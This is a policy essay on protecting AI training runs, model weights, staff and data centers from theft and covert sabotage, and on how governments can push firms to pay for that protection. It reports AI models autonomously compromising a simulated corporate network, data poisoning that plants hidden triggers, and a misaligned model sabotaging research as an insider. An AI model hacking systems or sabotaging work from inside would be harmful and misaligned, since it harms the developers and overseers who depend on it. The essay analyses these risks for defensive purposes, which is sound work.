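| What would be best for society | Pay for a backup | Go without one |

In the first case, a subsidy of a little over $30 million a year would lead the firm to do what is best for society. In the second, the firm already spends too much on protection, and a subsidy would encourage other firms to do the same.

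Advanced AI chips are closer to the first case, because buyers have few substitutes and the country loses more than any one firm when supplies stop. But subsidizing developers to buy from a second chip designer does little for security if both designers use TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Subsidizing utilities to buy spare transformers while transformer factories are full mostly raises prices and moves the shortage to other buyers.

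A government may also pay for something a company would have done anyway. TSMC received up to $6.6 billion in US grants for its Arizona plans, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend. It has since added $200 billion to those plans, citing strong demand from American customers. TSMC has also told Texas officials that a tax break would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there. That may be true, but a company that had already decided to build would have reason to say the same.

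Public money is best spent where buyers want a secure source but no firm can profit from being the first to provide one, as with germanium. Goujon and colleagues suggest guaranteed minimum prices and long-term purchase agreements for producers outside China, who could otherwise go bankrupt if Chinese firms cut their prices. Under a minimum price, the government pays only when the market price falls below it, so the policy costs little if the new producers are competitive.

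## Protecting training runs, models and staff from covert sabotage

A developer with plenty of chips and power can still lose months if someone secretly sabotages its training run. An intruder or a disloyal employee could alter the data, the code or the weights while every machine keeps working. The developer would get a worse model than it paid for and might not know why.

### Why quiet damage may serve an attacker better

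Sabotage of a training run is harder to recognize than a fire at a data center, because a model can also turn out worse than expected for innocent reasons, such as a software bug or a design that worked only on small models. The developer may blame its own researchers and abandon a good idea. If it never identifies the attacker, threats of retaliation will do little to deter sabotage.

Quiet damage can also cost more time. If the developer still has a clean copy from just before the tampering, the delay is

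$$D = (t_{\text{found}} - t_{\text{tampered}}) + t_{\text{diagnosis}}$$

If tampering begins on day 10 of a 90-day run, a developer that notices two days later and finds the cause in a week loses nine days. A developer that notices only when it tests the finished model, and investigates for a month, loses 110 days. If it doesn't find the cause and trains again on the same corrupted data, it loses another 90.

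The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings.

The results of covert sabotage are less certain than those of a missile strike. The attacker may never learn whether it worked, and developers may catch the damage because they test their models throughout training. No government or lab has publicly confirmed that a state sabotaged a frontier training run. This is only weak evidence that training runs are safe, because successful sabotage would look like an ordinary failure.

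### How AI has made attacks cheaper

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks on their own. According to AISI, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a fairly easy network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In December AISI published results from a much harder test, called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger defenses and no planted way in. AISI gave OpenAI's models one goal, to take control of the research division's Windows computers, and no instructions on how to do it.

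| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

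The test conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve the models' results.

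The test had no active defenders, and a frontier lab should have them, so the success rate is a poor forecast of what would happen at one. The price is more informative, because at $168 a run, an attacker with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 runs, enough to try every supplier, contractor and utility that a lab depends on.

An attacker would need a model without working safeguards, and could get one by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could be freely available in 2027, though AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the latest jumps in ability.

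Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, explains why this undermines the usual defense, in which organizations stack up many imperfect barriers and rely on one of them to stop an intruder. An AI can keep probing until it finds the hole in each. AI can also help defenders, since most major past intrusions exploited simple lapses such as default passwords. Lohn told a US congressional commission in April that the danger was still "more hypothetical than realized", but the December test makes it considerably less hypothetical.

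### RAND's security levels and what has followed

The usual scale for judging a lab's defenses comes from a 2024 RAND report on the theft of model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The researchers estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class.

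| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time a lab needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and ordinary insiders | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Highly sophisticated attackers | 2 to 3 years |
| SL5 | States with billion-dollar budgets | At least 5 years, with government support |

The times are estimates from *AI Security Priorities*. Frontier labs are now at roughly SL3, according to the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap*. It also notes reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release.

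Work since 2024 has concentrated on the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. A nonprofit task force that includes security staff from frontier labs published a first draft standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A five-year program starting now would finish in late 2031, so labs can meet that target only if they begin the slow parts, such as buildings and chip design, well before they decide to switch it on.

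RAND has also extended the scale from weights to techniques. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to obtain a lab's techniques. Better techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so stealing them could save a rival years. Techniques are also harder to guard than weights, because staff know them and can reveal them in casual conversation.

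Both RAND scales measure protection against theft. The draft SL5 standard also covers tampering and interruption, but its building requirements depend on whether the lab is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. A government that requires labs to reach SL4 should therefore say which attacks it has in mind.

### Catching sabotage during a run

**Checked data.** Developers take much of their training data from the internet, so an attacker can tamper with it without breaking into anything. Lohn cites research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. AISI concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. But making a model worse at everything would probably take far more bad data, which is easier to notice.

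A developer can record where each batch of data came from and keep a digital fingerprint of it to detect any later change. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automated checks and human review. They concede that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker. The developer can also train small models with and without the new data and compare them.

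**Reproducible runs.** A developer that can repeat part of a training run exactly can check whether anyone interfered with it. *America's Endangered AI* describes a similar check for models in use, in which defenders rerun a small sample of responses on trusted, isolated machines and investigate any differences.

The check takes little compute when applied to training. If a saboteur has altered 1% of the steps in a run, a random sample of 300 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one altered step. A 90-day run with 20-second steps has 388,800 steps, so rerunning 300 of them uses less than 0.1% of the run's compute. If the saboteur altered only one step in a thousand, the developer would have to rerun 3,000 steps for the same chance, which is still under 1% of the run's compute.

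The reruns should use different chips from the original run. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that an attack on Nvidia's chips could distort training calculations, and a rerun on the same compromised machine might repeat the error. Chips can also add the same numbers in a different order each time, which produces small rounding differences, and a careful saboteur could hide changes among them. Developers can keep the order the same, though this usually slows the calculations. Reruns can't reveal poisoned data or bad code, because the rerun would repeat the same calculation.

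**Signed code and checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run. A digital signature lets the developer confirm that nobody has changed a checkpoint or a program since an authorized person approved it. Under the draft SL5 standard, only tested and signed code may run on machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights. A signature can't show that the code was sound when someone signed it, so the review before signing matters more.

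**Separation of duties.** Suppose 200 employees can each change a training run alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of secretly working for a hostile state. The chance that at least one of them does is 18%. If every change needs two people, a saboteur needs an accomplice, and the chance that at least two of the 200 are agents is under 2%. Giving only 50 people access reduces that chance to about 0.1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a state that can place one agent may be able to place two, and some colleagues approve changes without reading them.

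Anthropic reportedly requires several employees with separate keys to approve access to its most sensitive weights. To protect against sabotage, a lab needs the same rule for changes to data, code and settings.

Developers also train smaller models first to forecast how well a large one should perform. When a run falls well short of the forecast, the security team should routinely investigate alongside the researchers. Otherwise nobody will look for sabotage until several runs have failed.

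### Isolated networks and protected hardware

The draft SL5 standard would put model development on a network with no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" within that network would hold the most sensitive weights. Each enclave would be in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

Limiting how fast data can leave an enclave is a strong defense against theft. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to send out a full copy of a model with one trillion two-byte weights. But the limit doesn't stop a saboteur, who may only need to bring in a few altered lines of code.

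It also conflicts with dispersal. Updates between sites that share a training run would be far over the limit, so the sites would have to send them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across distant sites infeasible, though they speculate that some kinds of training could manage with one delivery a day. A main site with a spare elsewhere fits these rules much better, because the developer needs to move the weights only occasionally.

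Chips can provide some protection through "confidential computing". The chip processes data inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read, and it supplies cryptographic proof of which program is running there. The sealed area guards against theft, and the proof helps against sabotage because an altered program would fail the check. Most work so far concerns running finished models rather than training new ones, according to *AI Security Priorities*, and chipmakers generally don't claim protection against someone who can physically attack the chip.

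A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model and run it without releasing the weights. It is probably several years from production. Since it would run only finished models, it wouldn't protect a training run.

| Measure | Theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Strong | None |
| Secure weight module | Strong | Protects finished models only |
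| Confidential computing | Strong, except against physical attack | Some, by detecting altered programs |
| Isolated network | Strong | Strong against outsiders, weak against insiders and bad data |
| Two-person approval | Strong | Strong, if it covers changes as well as access |
| Staff vetting | Some | Some |
| Signed code and checkpoints | Some | Strong against later changes |
| Data screening | None | Some |
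| Rerunning samples | None | Strong against altered calculations |

A lab that buys only the measures at the top of the table could keep its weights secret and still lose its next model.

### What a panel of experts would do first

*AI Security Priorities*, which researchers from RAND, Irregular and other organizations published in July 2026, tries to rank what the field should do. It draws on more than 20 experts. Five gave early interviews, 14 attended a workshop and rated the importance of proposed projects, and seven others estimated the effort each project would take.

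The workshop participants used a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them. They then calculated

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{importance}}{\text{effort} \times (\text{existing projects} + 1)}$$

| Rank | Most important (score) | Most cost-effective (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage (46.9) | Public hub for security guidance (2.29) |
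| 2 | Sharing government intelligence with labs (46.8) | Methods for auditing AI companies (1.74) |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access (46.0) | Specifications for elite test attacks on labs (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.7) | Plans for responding to incidents (1.00) |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.0) | Risk management for AI agents (0.84) |

The conversion gives enthusiasts a lot of influence. A project scores 10 if all ten members of a panel rate it 4, but 20.8 if two rate it 5 and the other eight rate it 3. The order within the top ten also means little, because opinions varied so much that, with at most 14 raters, a typical average could easily be off by about 12 points, which is the gap between first place and tenth.

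Some of the researchers also disclose a financial interest in the results. Irregular sells test attacks and audits, the subjects of the second and third most cost-effective projects. Its staff, including two co-founders who own shares in the company, helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another contributor co-founded a startup that sells tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers examine the work with these interests in mind. Audits and test attacks are sensible whoever proposes them, but a government shouldn't treat the ranking as neutral evidence for buying them.

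The list is more useful for choosing projects than for deciding what order to do them in. None of the ten projects in the table is mainly about detecting sabotage during training, though the people running the proposed test attacks would look for ways to sabotage important work as well as ways to steal.

### Vetting and protecting staff

North Korean agents have obtained remote American technology jobs with stolen identities, and a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Ordinary employers check criminal records and past jobs. Government clearances also examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, to find out whether someone could bribe or blackmail the person. *AI Security Priorities* recommends adapting these checks for lab employees with sensitive access and repeating them periodically.

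The draft SL5 standard sorts staff into five tiers, so most face only basic checks and a few face intensive ones. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out the most capable states, and suggest governments may have to help.

Vetting can't identify someone who becomes vulnerable later. *America's Endangered AI* cites press reports that Chinese and Russian intelligence services blackmail technology workers or draw them into romances, sometimes after a message on LinkedIn. Lohn says China has tempted and coerced AI researchers to move there. A lab should give staff a confidential way to report such approaches and make clear that they won't be fired for reporting one. An employee who expects to be fired has a reason to keep the secret, which gives the blackmailer more power.

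A few specialists may also need physical protection, such as secure transport and advice on home security, especially during a crisis. The lab can make them less attractive targets by ensuring that others can do their work. But this spreads knowledge, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify the main defense against theft of know-how as dividing knowledge so that few people see the whole. If only one person understands a critical system, a spy has few people to recruit, but losing that person could stop the project. Having two or three people in separate locations who understand the system would be a reasonable compromise in most cases.

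Some governments restrict researchers' movements. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. Such limits make researchers harder to recruit or kidnap, but they also cut them off from colleagues abroad and may persuade some to emigrate.

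The hardest question for American labs concerns foreign-born staff. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the frontier researchers in US labs are Chinese nationals, and that China's government exploits their family and financial ties to the mainland. They write that the government also uses US citizens as sources, so a ban based on nationality would miss some sources.

Excluding foreign nationals would also slow research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a ban slows a lab's research by 15%, or 1.8 months a year, that a successful insider attack would set the lab back six months, and that the ban would halve the chance of one. The ban would save more time than it lost only if the chance of a successful attack without it was above 60% a year. Lohn instead recommends visas and a welcoming climate to attract and keep foreign researchers, and notes that American policies that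 drove such people away have helped China recruit them. Checking individuals according to their access seems much better than excluding whole nationalities.

### What security costs researchers

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much strict security slows AI research. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the first two levels of protection for know-how add little burden, and the third is manageable for an ordinary company. The top two could change how a lab works by isolating facilities and limiting researchers' travel and communication. The only available figure is a design target for the secure weight module, which should slow a model by less than 10%. That figure covers computing speed, not how fast researchers work.

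In an invented example, isolation makes everyone's research 10% slower, so the lab loses about five weeks a year. If isolation also cuts the annual chance of a six-month delay due to sabotage from 20% to 5%, it saves about four weeks a year on average. The lab then loses slightly more time than it saves, though preventing theft might justify the difference. But if only a fifth of its researchers have to work in isolation, and the protection is just as good, the lab loses only about one week a year to slower research.

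This favors strict rules for the few systems that hold weights or control training, and lighter ones elsewhere. The burden of these rules may also shrink as AI agents do more of the research, since agents don't need to attend conferences or work from home. But the agents would need monitoring too. Thiergart and colleagues count a compromised or misaligned model as an insider threat, because it could sabotage research from within the isolated network.

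## Why firms resist the cost and what governments can do about it

Strict security costs a lab money and takes time away from research, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Private firms own most of the data centers and employ most of the specialists, so a government that wants better protection has to change those firms' incentives.

### What a firm leaves out of its calculation

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a protective measure costs a firm $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack on its main site from 1% to 0.5%. A successful attack would cost the firm $10 billion. It would cost the country $50 billion, including the firm's loss, the delay to AI development and the harm to customers and suppliers.

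The measure saves the firm an average of $50 million a year (0.5% of $10 billion), which is too little for the firm to buy it. It would save the country $250 million a year, because another $40 billion of the loss falls on others. The firm leaves this external cost out of its calculation.

The firm needs no persuasion to buy a measure that halves the risk for less than $50 million a year, and a measure that costs more than $250 million isn't worth buying at all. Government policy matters for measures that cost between those amounts.

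The probability of attack matters as much as the cost, and nobody knows it. With these losses, the firm would pay for the measure if it thought the yearly chance of an attack was above 2%, while the country should want it if the chance is above 0.4%. A government may have intelligence that the firm lacks. If it could convince the firm that the real chance was 3%, the firm would expect to save $150 million a year and would buy the measure on its own. This is a good reason for the intelligence sharing that the experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked highly.

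If the firm expects the government to cover half of its $10 billion loss after an attack, the measure is worth only $25 million a year to it. Some costs also fall on nearby communities. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* points out that an officer answering an alarm at a data center will probably come from a few miles away, while the center's customers may be thousands of miles away. The local force may not have the training or equipment for a serious attack.

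Competition widens the gap. Suppose the measure also delays each new model by two weeks. If only one firm adopts it, that firm loses $200 million in sales to rivals and would need a subsidy of more than $250 million a year to agree. If every firm adopts it, each might lose only $20 million in sales, and a subsidy of a little over $70 million would be enough. A firm that acts first therefore falls behind, even if all the firms would accept the same burden together. A national rule solves this problem among domestic firms but not with foreign ones.

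### The firms' best arguments

Firms have three serious objections to security rules, and each is right about some measures.

Firms say that rules become outdated quickly. The threat to data centers has changed a great deal since early 2026, and a rule written in 2024 would probably have focused on fences and hackers and left out drones. This objection is strong against rules that specify equipment but weaker against a rule that specifies a result, such as resuming training within two weeks of losing any one site, because the firm can change its methods as the threat changes.

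Firms also say that delay helps rivals. If an attack would set the country back 12 months, halving a 1% yearly risk of attack saves about two days a year on average. A measure that does this but slows development by more than two days a year would lose more time than it saves. At a 10% yearly risk, the break-even delay would be about 18 days a year. Firms are therefore right to resist rules that hold up construction or research when the risk is low. But many useful measures, such as storing copies of the weights elsewhere, cost money but cause hardly any delay.

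The third objection is that defending against foreign states is the government's job. Nobody expects a software company to buy missile interceptors, and only governments can retaliate or run spies. But the firm decides where to build, how many sites to use and where to keep its backups. A firm that puts a whole training run in one building makes the government's job harder and has no strong claim that taxpayers should bear the entire cost. A fair division would make each side responsible for the measures it controls.

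### How the United States tried to disperse its industry

The American government faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private manufacturers to spread out in case of a Soviet atomic attack. Truman's *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951) noted that American companies had been spending about $18 billion a year on new plants and equipment, mostly in areas already crowded with industry. Truman left existing factories alone, "lest the remedy become worse than the ill", and aimed the policy at new and expanding ones.

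The government asked firms to build 10 to 20 miles from dense cities, industrial districts and major military bases. The historian Peter Galison describes the method in *War against the Center*. The Commerce Department told communities to mark on a map every four-mile-wide circle that held 16,000 workers in defense-related industries or 200,000 residents. These circles together formed the likely target zone, and new plants were supposed to go at least ten miles beyond it but within the same local market.

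No law compelled firms to comply, but Truman's policy reserved tax relief, scarce building materials and emergency loans "to the greatest extent practicable" for plants that met the standard. It also favored dispersed sites for defense contracts.

The tax relief was the main attraction. A firm with a "certificate of necessity" could deduct the cost of a plant from its taxable income over five years instead of the usual 10 to 25 years or more, according to the Office of Defense Mobilization's *Summary Statement No. 2*. It owed much the same tax in the end, but it paid later and could use the money in the meantime.

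An association of rural electric cooperatives, which competed with private utilities, calculated what a certificate was worth. Its figures appear in the Senate Finance Committee's *Rapid Amortization of Emergency Facilities*, the record of a 1957 hearing. A $1 million certificate let a utility postpone $442,000 of tax. The association put the total benefit at $1.5 million by assuming the savings would earn 6% interest for 33 years. At that rate, the certificate was worth about $215,000 when the utility received it, which reduced the cost of the plant by a little over a fifth.

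Regions that already had industry fought the policy. A month before Truman's order, congressmen from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes had defeated a proposal by Albert Rains of Alabama to force new defense plants inland, according to TIME's *National Affairs Spread Out*. Joe Martin, the House Republican leader, complained that Truman was flouting the will of Congress. Senator Theodore Green of Rhode Island argued that compact industrial areas were easier to defend than scattered plants. Green had a point, and it also applies to data centers, because a few air defense batteries can cover one cluster but not twenty distant sites.

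When the Senate later proposed to write dispersal into the Defense Production Act, the Rhode Island congressman John Fogarty warned the House that a loose reading could rule out his whole state, because Providence and its defense plants dominated it. He thought the amendment's wording alone would scare industry away from struggling towns such as Woonsocket. Some of the places that stood to gain from dispersal were also unhappy. The American Society of Planning Officials' *Impact of Large Industries on Small Communities* (1951) described small towns that were having new industries "forced" upon them.

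Manufacturers were less hostile, but they wanted to know how much the government would force them to do. Galison recounts that officials at a September 1951 meeting in Washington assured them that the government didn't intend to lower productivity or make them move to distant states. Some business leaders favored dispersal but expected it to be very expensive. Ben Moreell, who chaired the Jones & Laughlin steel company, backed a plan to disperse a quarter of the country's steelmaking capacity. The plan would have cost about $10 billion, more than half of what American industry had been spending each year on new plants and equipment.

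Nobody seems to have worked out how much investment the program moved. According to Galison, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax relief by mid-June 1955, and the government had approved 58 area surveys by 1956. But the $30 billion counts all approved investment, including any that would have gone to the same place without the program. The Office of Defense Mobilization found that the tax relief had encouraged new capacity "to an unexpectedly high degree", but that doesn't show that it changed where firms built.

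TIME's *Better Defense and Better Business* reported in 1955 that the Pentagon was deeply worried by the lack of progress in dispersing industry, and that 15 well-aimed hydrogen bombs could destroy two-fifths of American industrial capacity. At a 1960 House hearing quoted by Ptak (2015), the head of civil defense said the government was still urging dispersal. Congressman Chet Holifield replied, "There has been no dispersal." He said there had only been growth, since none of the industrial centers had shrunk.

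Some factories did move to the suburbs, but they had begun moving for commercial reasons. The Regional Plan Association's *New Industrial Location in the New York Metropolitan Region* (1952) counted 2,658 new plants between 1946 and 1950, before the policy had much influence. Firms put 78% of them outside New York City. Yet half were within 15 miles of downtown Manhattan, a distance that would have given them little protection from a large bomb.

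Congress added dispersal to the Defense Production Act in 1956 and removed it in 1992, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. The provision had little effect while it was in force. *Candidate Industrial Preparedness Program* (Cannell and Schuert, 1980) found that researchers had studied the survival of industry intensively in the 1960s, but no national policy had emerged.

The government used the same tax certificates to get more factories built quickly for the Korean War and to get them built in safer locations. When the two aims conflicted, it probably put capacity first. Idaho Power, for example, received $65 million of certificates for two hydroelectric projects, whose location depended on a river. The ten-mile standard also assumed attacks with atomic bombs. Within about two years both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, which made ten miles look much too close.

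Private ownership can't fully explain why industry stays concentrated. The Soviet state owned its factories, and a Soviet civil defense text recommended dispersal, but Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* found little evidence that the state had made it national policy. Concentrated industry is efficient, and state planners value efficiency as much as shareholders do.

AI would be easier to disperse than American industry was in the 1950s. At the growth rate in the earlier illustration, two years after a country adopted a rule, 84% of its compute would be newer than the rule. A policy that applies only to new data centers could therefore cover most of a country's compute within a few years, whereas American industry had already built most of its factories by 1951. Dispersal is also cheaper for AI, since a network for training across many sites adds less than 1% to the cost of building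 them.

### A modern rule for electrical substations

More recently, the US government told private owners of the power grid to guard against attack. In April 2013 gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month. In March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the industry's standards body, NERC, to write a physical security standard. NERC wrote the standard, CIP-014, within three months, and it took effect in October 2015.

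Under CIP-014, the owner of large transmission substations must identify which ones could cause widespread instability or cascading blackouts if an attacker disabled them. An independent party checks the result. The owner then assesses the threats to each critical substation and the control center that operates it, and writes a security plan, which an independent reviewer also examines. Regulators can impose large fines, and utilities can usually recover the cost from their customers through regulated prices.

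The standard doesn't set a wall height, so it hasn't become outdated as the ten-mile rule did. It also requires spending only where a loss would affect many people. Both features would suit AI. But an owner can satisfy the standard with an unambitious plan, because it may reject the independent reviewer's recommended changes if it records its reasons.

In December 2022 an attack on two substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers, and FERC asked NERC whether CIP-014 should cover more sites. In 2023 NERC decided to keep the standard's scope but called for more consistent risk assessments. The standard therefore doesn't require anyone to protect the only substation serving a data center unless losing it would also destabilize the wider grid.

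For AI, part of the method would have to change so that the government decides which sites matter most to the country, using a confidential register of compute, and then tells the owners. A utility can model what happens to the grid when a substation fails, but an AI developer doesn't know how much capacity its competitors have or which suppliers they share.

### The instruments a government can use

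| Instrument | Who bears the cost | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Firms, then their customers | Firms satisfy rules that no longer fit the threat |
| Designation as critical infrastructure | Hardly anyone, unless duties follow | The label changes nothing |
| Conditions in government contracts | The government, through higher prices | Only the systems it buys are protected |
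| Faster permits for protected sites | Firms, and neighbors who get less say | Firms can get the speed without the protection |
| Subsidies and tax relief | Taxpayers | They pay for things firms would have done anyway |
| Insurance with a public backstop | Firms, and taxpayers after a disaster | Cheap cover weakens the incentive to protect |
| Joint funding | Firms and taxpayers | Each firm waits for the others to pay |

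**Mandatory standards.** In the opening example, a standard would leave the firm $50 million a year worse off and the country $150 million better off. It is the only instrument here that fully solves the problem of who goes first, because every domestic firm has to comply at once. A government needs a simple threshold for who is covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes an American bill on environmental reporting that would apply to AI data centers above 50 megawatts. A security standard could use a similar cutoff, with stricter duties for sites that train frontier models.

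Governments also need to set the size of penalties carefully. A firm won't spend $100 million to avoid a fine of $10 million a year, but it may build abroad if the penalty is grossly disproportionate.

**Designation.** Governments have long ranked private facilities by importance. At the end of 1952, Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to give them security ratings in Executive Order 10421. In the United States today, designating a sector as critical infrastructure assigns a federal agency to work with it and helps with sharing information, but doesn't by itself oblige firms to do anything.

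Designation has some diplomatic value. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not use cyberattacks to damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary, and each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A country that designates its training sites as critical can at least say that an attack on them would violate the norm.

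Designation can also bring legal powers. A bill by Senator Tom Cotton would let private owners of certain sites have anti-drone weapons, including guns and nets. Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI data centers could qualify if the Department of Homeland Security designated them as high-risk. A critic quoted in the same article objects to giving such powers to companies with "minimal public accountability". That worry is reasonable and supports the strict licensing suggested earlier.

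**Contract conditions.** A government that buys AI services can make protection a condition of the contract. The firm in the example would agree only if the contract brought in more than $50 million a year in profit, since the measure is already worth $50 million to it.

The main risk is that the firm protects a separate system for its government customer and leaves its training site as it was. The contract would reduce exposure only if it also covered the training site, which the government never uses directly. A contract is also a convenient place to settle what the government may do with the firm's compute in an emergency.

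**Faster permits.** If the cost of delay rises in proportion to a site's size, the Carnegie Endowment's estimate implies that saving three months on a gigawatt site is worth about $1.25 billion to its developer. That would pay for the $100 million measure for more than 12 years, and faster permits would cost the treasury little. Offering them looks like the best bargain for a government whose developers are short of time but have plenty of money.

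A government can trade faster construction for better security only if it doesn't first allow faster construction without conditions. In January 2025, President Biden signed an order that offered federal land for AI data centers and asked developers to meet security standards in return. President Trump revoked it that July and sped up construction on federal land without asking for those standards.

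Federal officials also control only some of the permits. Private developers still face local zoning boards and state moratoriums. Local opposition delayed or stopped more than 75 projects worth an estimated $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September*. A deal that overrides local objections in the name of security could increase that opposition. Once a site is running, the developer no longer needs the permit, so the agreement should let the government impose penalties if the developer lets the protection lapse.

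**Subsidies and tax relief.** A subsidy of just over $50 million a year would be enough in the example, but the government doesn't know that figure, and the firm has an incentive to claim it needs the full $100 million. Competitive bidding helps with this problem. The government can ask several firms how much they would need to add a given amount of spare training capacity, then subsidize the one that asks for the least.

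Faster tax deductions, which the government favored in the 1950s, would add little incentive in the United States today. Since 2025 the law has let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers, in the first year. Only buildings and a few other items, which make up the smaller part of a site's cost, are still written off over long periods. A new tax incentive would have to be a credit, which reduces the tax owed instead of postponing it. Its cost to the public would at least be easier to see. The rural cooperatives objected in 1957 that tax deductions hid subsidies that Congress should vote on openly.

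**Insurance.** Insurers could reward protection with lower premiums. But ordinary property policies exclude war, and many cyber policies exclude serious attacks by states, so firms often can't insure against the attacks that matter most. A public backstop, in which the government agrees to pay the largest claims, could make insurance against these attacks available. The United States created one for terrorism in 2002. It pays 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible, but for most types of insurance it doesn't cover attacks in a war that Congress has declared.

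However, insurance doesn't remove the external cost, because the premium reflects only the firm's expected loss and not the country's. A fair premium for a $10 billion loss with a 1% yearly chance is $100 million. The protective measure would cut the premium to $50 million, so the firm would still be spending $100 million to save $50 million. The backstop improves protection mainly if the government requires certain measures as a condition of cover. If it offers cheap cover to everyone, firms have less reason to protect themselves than before.

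**Joint funding.** Firms can jointly buy protections that benefit all of them but that none would find worth buying alone, such as a reserve of spare transformers. Since 2006, American utilities have had a program in which members promise to sell one another spare transformers after a terrorist attack. The government can also share the cost. *Disaster Planning for Oil and Gas Industries* (1955) listed matching federal funds, loans and guaranteed prices among the ways to help fuel companies prepare for an attack.

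A firm that expects to benefit whether or not it contributes has a reason not to, so a compulsory levy works better than asking for voluntary contributions. If the owners of ten gigawatts of data centers split the cost of the hundred spare transformers discussed earlier, they would pay $53 million per gigawatt, or 0.12% of construction costs.

Governments need different policies for different measures. Stored copies and tested restart plans are cheap and cause little delay, so a government can require them. Faster permits are a good incentive for firms to add costly features to new sites, such as a second power supply or room for another developer's work. Shared reserves need to be funded by a levy. Taxpayers should pay for air defense and intelligence because no firm can provide them.

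### The law in December 2026

Britain, the European Union and China all place security duties on at least some data centers. The United States has many proposals but leaves the physical protection of a private training site mostly to its owner.

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brought government support in emergencies but no new duties for operators. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require operators to manage risks and report serious incidents within 24 hours. As introduced, it covers data centers of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs one only for its own use. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

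The European Union's NIS2 directive requires companies that provide data center services to protect their systems, and the physical surroundings of those systems, from all kinds of hazards. But it doesn't treat a company's in-house data center as such a service, so a developer that trains on its own site may fall outside this part of the directive. The EU's AI Act fills some of this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act lets the European Commission fine violators from August 2026.

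The code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act is mainly about theft and unauthorized access. It tells developers to guard against insiders and against outsiders who don't work for a state, and leaves them to decide which other attackers to expect. Its aim is to protect the public from a stolen model, so a developer could probably comply and still lose a year's work to a single fire.

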